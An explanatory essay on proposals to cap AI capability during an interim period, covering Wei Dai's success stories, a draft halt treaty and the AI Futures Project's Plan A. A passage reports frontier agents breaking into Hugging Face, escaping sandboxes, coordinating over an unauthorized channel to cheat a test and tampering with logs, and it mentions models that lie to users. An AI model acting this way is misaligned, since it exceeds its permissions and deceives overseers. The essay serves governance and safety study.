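# Raising living standards with limited AI while the hardest decisions about AI wait

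## The proposal and where it came from

The Interim Quality-of-Life Improver is a proposed route to a good outcome from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The world's major powers would agree to limit how capable AI systems may become. While the limit holds, people would use relatively safe AI, weaker than the best they could build, to cure diseases and solve pressing scientific and technical problems. Meanwhile, safety researchers would work out how to build an AI that is both highly capable and very safe. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has argued about AI risk online since at least 2004, named this route in a September 2019 forum post, "AI Safety 'Success Stories'".

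The idea of choosing the order in which technologies arrive is older than Dai's proposal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed it in 2002 as differential technological development, which means delaying harmful technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the harmful ones. Dai recalls his own earlier version in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025). In 2004 he urged the Singularity Institute, a small group that then planned to build a benevolent superhuman AI itself, to put more effort into publicizing the dangers and into ways of raising human intelligence. He later suggested trying to delay all significant AI work until cloning or embryo selection had produced a generation of adult geniuses to do the safety research.

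Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected in a reply to the 2025 post that today's geniuses have probably done more for dangerous AI than for safe AI, so having more of them would bring the world to the same place sooner. The 2019 story also includes a delay, but in it people use the time to benefit from useful AI instead of producing more geniuses. Byrnes's objection still partly applies, because an AI good enough to speed up medical research may also be good enough to speed up AI research.

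### The terms

The frontier means the most capable AI systems that exist at a given time. Limited AI is AI that people keep less capable than they could make it, and use for practical benefits such as medicine and production. The agreed limit is called a capability ceiling, and the interim period is the time it stays in place while safety work and reflection continue. Dai's post uses the term AGI, or artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task.

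Compute is the chips, data centers and electricity that developers use to train and run AI. It is physical, so governments might be able to count it. Byrnes thinks superintelligence needs good ideas and not much compute. If he is right, any ceiling would be much harder to enforce.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, and it is difficult partly because of how developers build these systems. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a halt, explains that engineers use an automated training process to set a modern AI's hundreds of billions to trillions of numerical weights. The AI's behavior emerges from those weights rather than from handwritten code, so when something goes wrong, there is no faulty line to find and fix. The proposal says developers are not on track to solve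 alignment before they reach superintelligence. It offers general intuitions for this view rather than a full argument, on the grounds that the case for a halt requires only that success be far from guaranteed. It also notes that people who do not worry about misalignment may have other reasons to support a halt.

Developers or states race when they push AI capability forward because they fear a rival will get there first. *Against Racing to AGI* disputes the belief behind racing, which is that powerful actors, especially nations, serve their own interest by building highly capable AI before their competitors. The paper argues that racing increases the risk of nuclear instability and makes technical safety research less likely to work, and that the benefits of winning may be smaller than the racers suppose.

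*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against the same belief from its own assumptions, which are that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states care most about their own survival. Those assumptions might lead the United States to race, but a rival that shares them has to treat losing as a threat to its existence, so the race makes war between great powers more likely. It also raises the risk that someone loses control of the AI, and it endangers liberal democracy. If Katzke and Futerman are right, an agreement to stop would serve both sides, though that doesn't settle whether either side could trust the other to keep it.

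### Dai's five stories

A success story, in Dai's sense, is a scenario in which a line of safety research helps bring about a good outcome. He had noticed that researchers often described their goal in phrases like "safe and efficient AIs" and did not all mean the same thing. Asking each of them for the scenario in mind would show what they were really trying to build, and would make it easier to compare how ambitious the different efforts were. Besides the Interim Quality-of-Life Improver he listed four:

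- Sovereign Singleton: an autonomous, superhumanly intelligent AI takes over the world and runs it according to some specification of human values.
- Pivotal Tool: an AI that answers questions or carries out tasks performs one limited act that changes the whole situation, such as disabling every rival AI project, and then waits for instructions.
- Corrigible Contender: a semi-autonomous AI with no long-term aims of its own follows its users' short-term preferences and competes successfully against other AIs, including unaligned ones.
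- Research Assistant: a project that is already ahead uses AI helpers to do research or earn money, and so lengthens its lead on the way to one of the other stories.

Dai said that using limited AI during the delay may be "politically advisable and/or morally correct", and that the systems need not be state of the art in capability or efficiency. He did not elaborate. The political reason is presumably that voters and governments will accept a limit on AI for longer if they benefit from the AI it allows. The moral reason is presumably that sick and poor people have a claim to help now, whatever happens to superintelligence later. These reasons can conflict, since a government might want visible benefits quickly, while the people with the strongest moral claim might be those whose diseases take longest to cure.

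He then scored all five stories on seven dimensions.

| Story | Autonomy | Safety difficulty | Reliance on human safety | Capability lead needed | Tolerates a capability cost | Needs strong global coordination | Controlled access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign Singleton | High | Very high | Low | High | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pivotal Tool | Low | Medium | High | High | Yes | No | Yes |
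| Corrigible Contender | Medium | High | High | None | No | No | No |
| Interim Quality-of-Life Improver | Low | Low | Medium | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Research Assistant | Low | Low | Medium | Low | Some | No | Yes |

The Interim Quality-of-Life Improver has low autonomy because people stay involved in its decisions. For example, an AI might propose a drug molecule, but a person decides whether to test it.

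Dai also rated safety difficulty as low, though he called this his own subjective estimate and invited readers to dispute it. The rating makes sense only for the limited systems used during the interim period. Aligning a superintelligence is as hard in this scenario as in any other, but that work comes later, after researchers have had extra years of study.

Some of Dai's readers asked for more explanation of the reliance on human safety. By human safety he means how reliably people keep sound judgment and values when they receive new power and options. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike those they trained on, and Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be sturdier. Even well-aligned AI could give people power faster than they develop morally, invent temptations stronger than today's video games and social media, or produce persuasive but wrong moral arguments. Rohin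 Shah, then a doctoral student working on AI safety at Berkeley, thought the comparison with machine learning was weaker than it looks, because people can reason explicitly and should often notice when they are out of their depth. Dai replied that explicit reasoning also goes wrong, often for long stretches, and that some arguments might exploit it.

One commenter objected to the "high" entry for the Pivotal Tool, assuming that careful and competent people would use it. Dai answered that this changes how likely human failings are to cause trouble, but not how much the approach relies on humans. The same distinction helps explain the "medium" for the Interim Quality-of-Life Improver. Weak tools give people less power than a Pivotal Tool would, but humans still make all the large decisions, including the decision to end the interim period. They also have to cope with whatever new technologies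 limited AI brings, and Dai expects AI by default to speed up the development of such technologies faster than people learn to handle them.

The story requires no capability lead, because the agreement holds rivals back. A Sovereign Singleton or a Pivotal Tool, by contrast, has to act before its rivals can, so its makers must be well ahead. The agreement also makes it easier to accept safety measures that reduce capability. Such measures often leave an AI weaker than an unaligned one built with the same resources, but under a ceiling on capability, that weakness means somewhat slower progress on diseases, say, rather than defeat by a competitor.

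Of the five stories Dai considered, this is the only one that assumes global coordination strong enough to prevent unaligned competitors from arising.

The last entry, controlled access, means that only a small number of people get to use the AI, which at first seems odd in a plan to improve everybody's life. Dai did not explain it, but the most likely reading is that a few organizations run the systems and everyone else gets the products. That works well for a new vaccine, because patients don't need access to the AI that designed it. It works less well for benefits that come from using an AI directly, such as tutoring or help with running a small business. Controlled access therefore limits how much the plan can raise living standards, unless the ceiling is low enough that wide access is safe.

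These entries depend on one another. Without coordination, a rival can build something stronger, so the makers of the limited AI can no longer keep it weak for the sake of safety. They have to align a system powerful enough to compete. This is the situation of the Corrigible Contender, for which Dai rates the difficulty of the safety work as high. The engineering in the Interim Quality-of-Life Improver is easy because the design relies on coordination, which is politically hard to achieve. The Pivotal Tool replaces the treaty with a single act by a powerful machine, and Dai was wary of that as well. In the discussion under his post, he pointed out that the day after the act, many people and governments would want to get hold of the machine, and that acting unilaterally would have destabilized relations between states.

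Dai named each story after the kind of AI in it, so the name leaves out some of the proposal's assumptions, which are more ambitious than the AI itself. One reader complained of never being sure whether a name meant only the AI or also all the assumptions around it.

### The disagreement with Rohin Shah

Dai credited the story to Shah but could not find where Shah had told it. Shah was not certain either, but suggested the source might be his writing on AI that learns and follows human norms, in which people stay in charge of the future and use AI as a tool to make better decisions and develop better technology. He recalled having similar thoughts in early to mid 2018. Dai also credited Shah with the phrase "success story" in this sense, which gave Dai the idea for the post.

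Dai then asked whether Shah also had in mind strong global coordination to stop unaligned AI, which Shah had not mentioned. Shah called it "more of a free variable". He could imagine a world where the helpful AI loses no competitiveness, so very strong coordination is unnecessary, but also one where very powerful unaligned AI is easy to build, so the coordination is needed. He thought the difference between the two versions might be one of presentation, with Dai stressing coordination and Shah stressing norms, technology and quality of life.

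The difference between Shah's version and Dai's looks like more than presentation. If the helpful AI is fully competitive, then it isn't limited AI in Dai's sense, and nobody has gained any time. Shah's version then depends on a technical fact, that making AI safe reduces its capability little or not at all. Dai's depends on a political fact, and a person could reasonably believe either one without the other.

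Shah's general outlook may explain why he could leave the matter open. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), recorded that August, he estimated a 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even if longtermists (people who give great weight to the far future) made no further effort. The estimate was extremely rough, and he had not yet adjusted it for other researchers' opinions. His main reason was that he expected AI to develop gradually. Someone who expects this has less need for a treaty than Dai does.

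Both men saw a likeness to the Long Reflection, the philosopher Toby Ord's name for a time when humanity is safe from catastrophe and can work out what it truly wants. *For A Deep Reflection* opens with a passage about it from Ord's book *The Precipice*. *What is existential security* describes it as the second of Ord's three phases: humanity first lowers the risk of catastrophe and keeps it low, then reflects, and only then sets about achieving its potential.

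Dai's interim period would start earlier than that, while the danger is still present and an agreement is holding it off. In a 2024 post on "theories of victory" for AI governance, the research group Convergence Analysis allows for this kind of provisional safety. Its goal is a state in which the risk from AI is negligible, either indefinitely or for long enough that humanity can plan its future carefully.

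### What the story promises

The story offers benefits now, time, and a better decision later, and people can easily assume that getting one means getting the others.

Limited AI can help cure diseases with or without an agreement. A ceiling on AI capability may even reduce the benefits, since it rules out stronger systems that might have found more cures. The extra time comes only from the ceiling, so a world that stopped advancing AI would gain just as much time even if it didn't use the AI it had. More time doesn't by itself improve anyone's judgment. A commenter on a post by Dai argued that even close to its best case, governance only provides more time, and that the final solution has to come from technical research.

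Dai would add philosophy to the research. In later comments, he treats the difficulty of philosophical problems as a further reason to pause or stop AI. He also complains that AI companies' alignment teams include almost no professional philosophers, which he compares to building a particle collider with engineers and no physicists. He thinks it is enormously risky for advanced AI to arrive before people, or AIs, are reliably good at philosophy, even with obedient AI to help. By 2025 he had come to think that humans are bad at strategy too. He wrote that his conclusion was perhaps the same as twelve years earlier, which was to try to pause or slow the transition and use the time to figure things out.

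People who accept much of this still disagree about how capable AI should be allowed to become. The limit can be low if today's technology could do most of the good, but it has to be higher, and closer to the level at which AI becomes dangerous, if curing the hardest diseases takes AI as able as the best human experts. People also disagree about whether an agreement is necessary, as Dai and Shah did, and about how many people would die during the wait whom stronger AI could have saved.

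Byrnes told Dai that if the alternative to building superintelligence is that nobody on Earth builds it, the crux is whether that is feasible. Byrnes understood Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Singularity Institute's co-founder, to think that a delay might last an extra decade or two at best, after which the world would still need a different plan.

*Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* bases the choice among three strategies on how hard alignment is and how soon advanced AI will arrive. Cooperative development works best when alignment is easier and there is plenty of time. Seeking an advantage over rivals becomes more viable when time is shorter or alignment is moderately hard, particularly if cooperation looks unlikely, but it carries the most inherent risk. A global moratorium may be necessary if alignment is very hard or time is extremely short, but it is the least viable of the three.

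An agreement that held would still need an exit condition, a test that developers must meet before governments raise or remove the ceiling. Dai's post implies that the test is whether researchers have figured out how to build a very safe and highly capable AGI, but it doesn't say who would judge whether they had.

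## First position: stop near today's level and use what already exists

Some people think AI is already capable enough. They want an international agreement that halts the development of more capable general AI now, while everyone goes on using the models that exist. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains a complete draft treaty with a commentary on each article. Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, which Dai lobbied in 2004. They released it in November 2025, and it appeared in the proceedings of IASEAI, a conference on safe and ethical AI, in July 2026.

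They argue for stopping now, rather than closer to the danger, because developers can't reliably tell in advance when AI will acquire a dangerous ability. A government that waits for a warning may find that the dangerous model already exists. Governments would then have to limit not only training but also inference, which means running a finished model. Checking that a model isn't doing dangerous work is much harder than checking that nobody is building a new one. If the world stops early, governments mostly have to do the easier kind of checking.

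The case for stopping also rests on the size of the risk. Many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10%. Scher and colleagues point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. In a talk on the treaty, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher added that some rival plans, such as having American companies race ahead of China, leave only a couple of months to solve all the safety problems.

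Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, reaches a similar view because of a different worry in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026). He thinks AI companies' plans tend to end with AIs in charge of the world, whether or not the companies intend it. Not building superintelligent AI is the only plan he knows of that avoids this and isn't at least as doomed.

People can support this position and still think AI is useful. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely, and strong public support for doing so. Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* quotes several supporters who want a good deal of AI. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore wants people to "rapidly develop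 powerful AI tools that help cure diseases". Building new tools goes somewhat beyond using what already exists, so much depends on which ones an agreement would allow.

### What people could still build and use

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what an AI can do, but nobody can confidently predict its abilities before training it, so they limit the computation used in training. They count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a chip performs.

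| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Developers report code and data beforehand, use only approved methods, and need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, apart from specific exemptions |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, on a model older than the agreement | Prohibited, apart from specific exemptions |

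These figures are the four researchers' best guesses, and they expect negotiators to revise them. They chose the numbers to fit a second rule, which lets people keep up to 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Under realistic but optimistic assumptions, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in about two years. A hobbyist could therefore train a small model without asking permission, but an illegal run on the same equipment would be impractically slow.

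The upper limit is below what developers had already reached. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the limit. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models were above the limit. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty also set limits below what the great powers already had, and it made them scrap dozens of warships. Scher and colleagues' proposal would not require anyone to scrap models. Developers have released the weights of many models above the limit, so governments could not stop people from using those models, but they could stop large-scale retraining.

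A halt of this kind would therefore leave old general models at full strength, while most new ones would at first be weaker. But training methods will probably improve before any agreement takes effect, and Scher and colleagues accept that a model trained at the limit will then be more capable, potentially much more so, than one trained at that scale in 2025.

Owners would keep their data centers, which would run under inspection, and could still offer services such as the existing versions of ChatGPT. Chip factories would keep producing, although the American and Chinese governments could cap annual output to prevent any country from stockpiling chips for a sudden push to build superintelligence. People could also find better uses for existing models, since Scher and colleagues don't count prompting as a method for creating frontier models.

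They would keep new AI for particular purposes legal and want governments to encourage it, for example in medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials science, climate modeling and robots for specific tasks. The agreement's technical body could exempt work in areas such as self-driving cars, medical technology and safety evaluations, and could let it exceed 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision. Either the United States or China could veto an exemption.

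These exemptions matter at least as much as the old chatbots for raising living standards, but they are the vaguest part of the agreement. The draft leaves research on AI for scientific discovery unrestricted as long as it doesn't advance "general cognitive capabilities" toward superintelligence. That condition is easy to apply to a model that predicts how proteins fold, but harder to apply to one that reads the literature, proposes hypotheses and plans experiments across several sciences, since its usefulness comes largely from being general. A technical body that ruled cautiously would give up some cures, while a permissive one might approve the kind of system the agreement is meant to prevent.

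### Why they would also restrict research

A limit on computation alone would become less effective over time, because better training methods reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that this amount falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train would take 10²² in a little over four years, and 16 unmonitored chips can perform that much computation in a week. If the trend continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. The researchers are sure that governments shouldn't monitor those computers and doubt that they could.

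Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about 7.2, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. Another jump like that could come with little warning. An entirely different approach to AI might need far less computing power still.

So they would ban or control research that makes general AI more capable or much cheaper to train. The restrictions would also cover research on training across many scattered sites, better AI chips and better ways to manufacture them. They admit that restricting research is controversial and "normally a bad idea". They expect the restrictions to be enforceable partly because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide have the skills, and inspectors could interview many of them. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 set a precedent by treating information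 about nuclear weapons as secret by default, even when a private company produced it.

The nuclear comparison is imperfect, because AI researchers have published their methods openly for years and much of the know-how is already in private hands. This matters less if most new methods can be shown to work only in very large experiments, because a limit on computation would then slow research too, and less would depend on the research ban. If Byrnes is right that superintelligence needs good ideas and not much compute, stopping near today's level would depend almost entirely on the research ban, which is the part inspectors would find hardest to check.

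### How long it would last, and who would agree to it

Scher and colleagues want governments to prepare for a halt that could last decades. They grant that a five-year halt might substantially reduce the risk compared with the current race, but it might not be enough, because nobody knows how hard alignment is. Leaders who had prepared for a long halt could still end it early. The halt would also have to leave time to address other problems, including mass unemployment, misuse, and the concentration of power in whoever controls the AI. The restrictions might end once alignment researchers had a several-year record of solving the problems they set out to solve and had agreed on which methods work.

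The four researchers reject the objection that a short pause would be enough because AI could do the alignment research itself. They consider that plan an irresponsible gamble, though they don't claim it would certainly fail. They argue that early human-level systems might not solve the problem quickly, and that building more capable ones, which would have a better chance, carries more of the risk that the research is meant to remove. The early systems would also have to be trustworthy, or at least controllable, and the researchers think it would be hard to establish either with much confidence.

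They write that, as of mid-2025, neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt, and that no government will adopt the agreement immediately. They also list its drawbacks: the world would give up beneficial AI capabilities, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, industry and financial markets would lose money, and some governments might abuse their new powers. They offer a staged version that starts with transparency and confidence-building. They believe that leaders who understood the danger would act, but the danger is a stronger reason to act than it is evidence that leaders would.

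Stopping alone would achieve little. They estimate that an American pause would last perhaps six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement would last a couple of years.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who has worked with AI forecasters, considers the same problem for companies in *Against SURA* (2026). He would like a global pause that lasts decades, and thinks it offers the best chance of survival. But he objects to the view that a safety-minded company must stop even if its competitors won't. If the race continues, he would want that company to be ahead, so that it could use its lead to do safety research. People can therefore support a halt by treaty and still oppose unilateral halts, and Scher and colleagues' own estimates are a reason to take that position.

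### Plan S

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit group of forecasters, considers a similar halt called Plan S. Its scenario *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends a different course, Plan A, and compares it with four alternatives, including Plan S. In *Plan A*, a post published the day after the scenario, lead author Thomas Larsen (2026) defines Plan S as a halt on all progress in frontier capabilities, intended to last at least a few years. He notes that versions differ in what has to happen before progress resumes. The condition might be progress on alignment, reliable lie detectors, digital copies of human minds, or more intelligent humans, which is what Dai once had in mind.

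The web version of the scenario labels Plan S "Shut it all down", which is misleading because existing models keep running. Hamamoto (2026) describes the plan in *What Is AI 2040?*, a summary on a Japanese company's blog. A new American president seeks a global moratorium and China agrees. Governments track most AI chips, check that nobody is using them for large training runs, and ban research into better algorithms. Chips that used to train new models now serve users, so the amount of AI available roughly doubles. A halt on these terms might be an improvement in the short run for someone who mainly wants the benefits of present AI.

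By the end of 2030 in the story, the agreement covers 99% of the world's AI computing power and every advanced chip factory. Secret projects start in many places, but AI research becomes as disreputable among computer scientists as human cloning is among biologists. Talented people leave, and progress slows to a tenth of its former speed or less. Because this is a scenario, the figures are what its authors find plausible, not evidence that a ban would work this well.

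According to Hamamoto, the authors say they are sympathetic to Plan S and that it might be better than their own plan, Plan A. Plan S is simpler, so well-meaning regulators without much expertise would find it harder to botch. The authors recommend Plan A mainly because they expect a shutdown agreement to collapse, plausibly within a decade or so. They think the choice depends on how long a deal between the United States and China would last and how hard alignment is.

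A more drastic version would try to make the treaty's collapse less dangerous. Governments would destroy a large share of the existing AI chips, the factories that make them, and the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. They would also destroy the equipment for building those machines and disperse the engineers who know how to use it. If the treaty then failed, Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might need a decade or more to build what it needed to restart the race, which would give other countries time to intervene.

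They still decided against it. They believe inspectors can track chips and verify how the chips are used, so they don't think the extra warning time is clearly worth switching everything off. A world without AI chips might also be more vulnerable to cheating. A hidden stock of, say, 100,000 chips would matter little beside a large legal industry but could be decisive if everyone else had destroyed theirs.

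Dismantling is close to self-defeating if the goal is to raise living standards, because the models would survive as files but there would be far less hardware to run them on. Closing only the factories and keeping existing chips would not help for long, since an AI chip typically lasts a few years. Some of the same manufacturing processes also produce smartphone chips, so the losses might spread well beyond AI. A milder option is to limit the number of chips, and Larsen lists an agreement of that kind, modeled on arms reduction treaties, among the plans he wants someone to work out in detail.

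### Whether present AI is safe enough

This position assumes that existing AI is safe enough to keep using. Scher and colleagues do not think it is well aligned. They cite models that lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks, and they note that users can still easily get around developers' restrictions. They consider present AI acceptable because it is too weak to take control from humanity. They also wrote that as of August 2025, existing AIs "don't obviously seem capable enough" to advance the creation of superintelligence substantially just by running. That cautious statement covered only the models that existed then, and developers have since released and tested much stronger ones.

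In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its internal frontier agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports OpenAI's explanation that the agents were looking for the solutions to a cybersecurity test. Anthropic had reported similar incidents, in which agents escaped their restricted environments to cheat. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had documented dozens more across all the major AI companies.

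METR and another research group, Redwood Research, then investigated the agents' behavior. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes their findings. Ryan Greenblatt, who also co-wrote *AI 2040*, took part in the investigation. Between July 7 and July 13, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately communicated through an unauthorized channel. Within four hours, agents had found a general way to cheat on the test. They then cooperated for days to get the scoring system to accept the cheating, and some tried to tamper with the logs.

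According to beSpacific's 2026 repost of the full report, two METR employees and Greenblatt spent only six days in total at OpenAI's offices for the investigation. The repost also states that OpenAI made no undisclosed redactions that mattered to the investigators' conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report criticized OpenAI for demanding very restrictive terms and wanted investigators to have the kind of access that American air-crash investigators get. The same discussion quotes an agent that judged the activity malicious and refused to take part. Its refusal is somewhat encouraging, but other agents' participation is still a problem.

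These incidents count against some uses of present AI more than others. The agents at OpenAI were unreleased frontier systems, working on their own for days on a test of hacking skill. The limited AI in Dai's story leaves the decisions to people, and has neither the freedom nor the means to do anything similar. The incidents are much stronger evidence against the idea that agents can be left to work unsupervised because they are too weak to cause serious trouble. Closer supervision would make these agents safer, but also less useful.

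The incidents are harder to reconcile with the other part of the assumption, that running existing models cannot bring superintelligence much closer. Greenblatt describes the agents' work as several days of sustained research and development, even though its purpose was to cheat on a test. Agents that can organize such a project themselves might also be able to improve AI training methods if asked. By Scher and colleagues' own reasoning, governments would then have to police AI use as well as training, which the group warned might become impossible. If it did, the remaining choice would be to halt below today's level and retire the strongest models. The group's limits on training would not do that, because they leave existing models in use.

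Supporters of a halt can answer that it would let safety researchers study models that aren't constantly being replaced. In a race, developers release new models every few months, before researchers have had time to understand the failures of the previous ones. Greenblatt's summary came out six weeks after the period it covers. During a halt, those agents would still be among the most capable in the world when the findings arrived, and researchers could spend years learning why they misbehaved. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and submit the worst to deeper investigation, ideally by independent researchers. This work would be more useful if the models stayed the same. Developers could also retrain existing models to correct the faults, within the limit of 10²³ FLOP.

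This is a good answer for the interim period, since years of study would very likely make today's models safer to use in hospitals and laboratories. It is less convincing about superintelligence, because Scher and colleagues themselves expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in much more capable systems, where people could not recover from a failure. Hamamoto reports that the AI Futures Project makes a related complaint about Plan S. Alignment researchers have less to work with while capabilities stand still, so if the agreement broke down, they would enter the new race having made less progress than under Plan A. A long halt at today's level is therefore enough only if people can learn to align a superintelligence by studying far weaker AI. If they can't, someone eventually has to build stronger systems to study, and an agreement would have to settle how strong those could be.

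## Second position: let AI reach the level of top human experts, then pause

The AI Futures Project would let AI become considerably more capable than it is now before pausing its development. Its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* is the most detailed published account of an interim period. In it, AI matches top human experts in almost every profession by about 2035. Governments hold it at that level for several years while people use it to create wealth and work on alignment, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

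Larsen wrote the scenario with Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's *AI 2040 Plan A thread*. The same team produced *AI 2027*, a forecast that ended either in human extinction or with a few people holding power permanently. Plan A instead recommends a few key measures, and nearly everything else in the story is the team's guess at what would follow, Kokotajlo explained in 80,000 Hours' July 2026 interview, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, adds in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the scenario assumes the American government makes only good decisions, while other countries obstruct it when that suits them. The figures for growth and income therefore describe a world that the team thinks is unlikely.

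### From 2029 to 2040

In the scenario, AI agents improve steadily through 2028 but still need people to manage them. They disrupt enough jobs for AI to dominate that year's presidential election, and in 2029 the new president reaches an agreement with China. AI development stops for about six months while the two governments set up ways to check on each other. Within a year or two, most countries that have large AI programs or help make chips have joined a group called the Consortium.

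Kokotajlo now wishes they had written this part differently. He would have the United States regulate its own companies first and then ask China to match it, partly because an American government that had already made real sacrifices would be more convincing. The other reason is timing, since he gives a 50% chance that companies will have fully automated AI research by the end of 2028. An agreement signed in 2029 would therefore have about an even chance of coming too late.

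Development resumes in the early 2030s under a ceiling that the two governments raise together and at the same rate. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek continue to train and sell models, but only in data centers that both sides monitor. People everywhere can use the resulting AIs.

This ceiling is less definite than the limits on computation that Scher and colleagues propose. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan contains no procedure for governments to agree on what regulators should prohibit. Kokotajlo largely concedes this. He wants each government, rather than a global regulator, to regulate its own companies, watch what other governments allow, and complain, bargain or threaten when something alarms it. He hopes that experts would eventually make this process more orderly. Until then, governments would keep negotiating the ceiling, and any government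 that wanted a higher one could keep pressing for it.

In the story, AI reaches the level of top human experts around 2035, and the governments stop raising the limit on AI capabilities. Companies can keep making copies of these AIs but can't build more capable versions. The pause lasts about five years, and the governments could extend it if researchers had not solved alignment.

In 2040 people are confident enough in the AIs to give them some authority over the state. In Alexander's example, the American president and the Chinese leader still make everyday policy, but an aligned AI controls the nuclear missiles and refuses to launch them for somebody attempting a coup. The authors want this because, once AI is aligned, the worst remaining dangers come from people. Superintelligence follows soon afterward, though Alexander says this is mainly to keep the story moving, and that the AIs could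 take until 2100 if they needed to. Mowshowitz reports in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who criticized drafts of the scenario, would prefer a slower handover, and that the authors would too.

### The four principles

The first principle is to buy time by preventing an intelligence explosion, in which AIs take over AI research and build better AIs, speeding up progress until it far outpaces human understanding. Instead, progress would continue at roughly the pace of recent decades. Kokotajlo thinks this is the most important part of the plan.

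The next part of the plan is research transparency. Companies would publish what happens in the data centers where they train frontier models, including their methods. Their customers' conversations would stay private, and they would not have to publish the models' weights. Outside researchers could then look for safety problems, and the public could check whether a company or a president had trained AIs to be secretly loyal to them. Kokotajlo compares this to the list of ingredients on food. His co-authors were less sure that transparency had to be total, and some thought ordinary auditing would probably be enough. Kokotajlo thinks transparency is probably the least likely part of the plan to happen.

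The third principle is broad diffusion. If nobody races ahead and everybody can see how the best AIs work, other companies and countries will catch up. The authors fear that if one company or government controls the only large workforce of expert AIs, other countries might go to war to avoid falling under its power. Instead of broad diffusion, Dai's story has access limited to a small number of people.

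The last principle, reversibility, deals with a danger the other three create. The number of AI chips keeps growing throughout the plan because the economy and safety research both need them. If the agreement collapsed, anyone who went back to racing would have far more hardware than in 2029.

Tom Davidson calculates how much difference this would make in a Forethought paper, *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. In the scenario, the world's compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and about 100-fold again by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. The explosion would therefore be about 25 times faster in 2033, after two tenfold increases, and roughly 600 times faster in 2040, after four. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

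Under this proposal, if the agreement fails, governments destroy the chips built since it began, which returns everyone roughly to where they started. To make this possible, each side puts its new data centers where the other can reach them. The United States might build in Mongolia, for example, and China in Canada.

Davidson doubts that governments would destroy the data centers of a country that broke the agreement. If the United States broke it, China could destroy the American data centers and lose its own in return, or it could keep them and join the race. Destroying data centers would not be enough either, because robots could soon build new chip factories and data centers. Governments would have to destroy the factories and robots too, and by then these would make up most of the physical economy.

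This is a serious problem for a plan to raise living standards, because the more the plan succeeds, the more people lose by reversing it. Kokotajlo thinks the same fact will give governments stronger reasons each year to keep the agreement, since breaking it would set their economies back further. Both can be right, because a rich interim period would make a breakdown less likely but would also make governments less willing to destroy the chips if one came.

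Davidson would instead start by banning new data centers and chip factories and letting software improve slowly. If that turned out badly, governments could still allow more chips later, whereas it would be very hard to persuade them to give up chips they already had. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project calls Davidson's criticism constructive, and Kokotajlo considers the alternative very reasonable. He still prefers to let hardware grow, because nobody can uninvent an algorithm and because he suspects new kinds of AI are more dangerous than larger numbers of a familiar kind. Abundant chips would also let developers choose a safer design that needed ten times as much computing power. Davidson's version would probably make people richer more slowly, since there would be fewer chips to run AI workers.

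### How rich people would become

The economic projections treat expert-level AIs as an extra population of workers. The human population grows by a couple of percent a year at most, but Kokotajlo expects the number of AI workers to double once or twice a year, as fast as factories can make chips and robots. At first these workers are a small part of the economy and can do only desk jobs, so they add little to growth. Later, robots take over physical work too. Once the AI workforce is larger than the human one, the economy grows almost as fast as the AI workforce.

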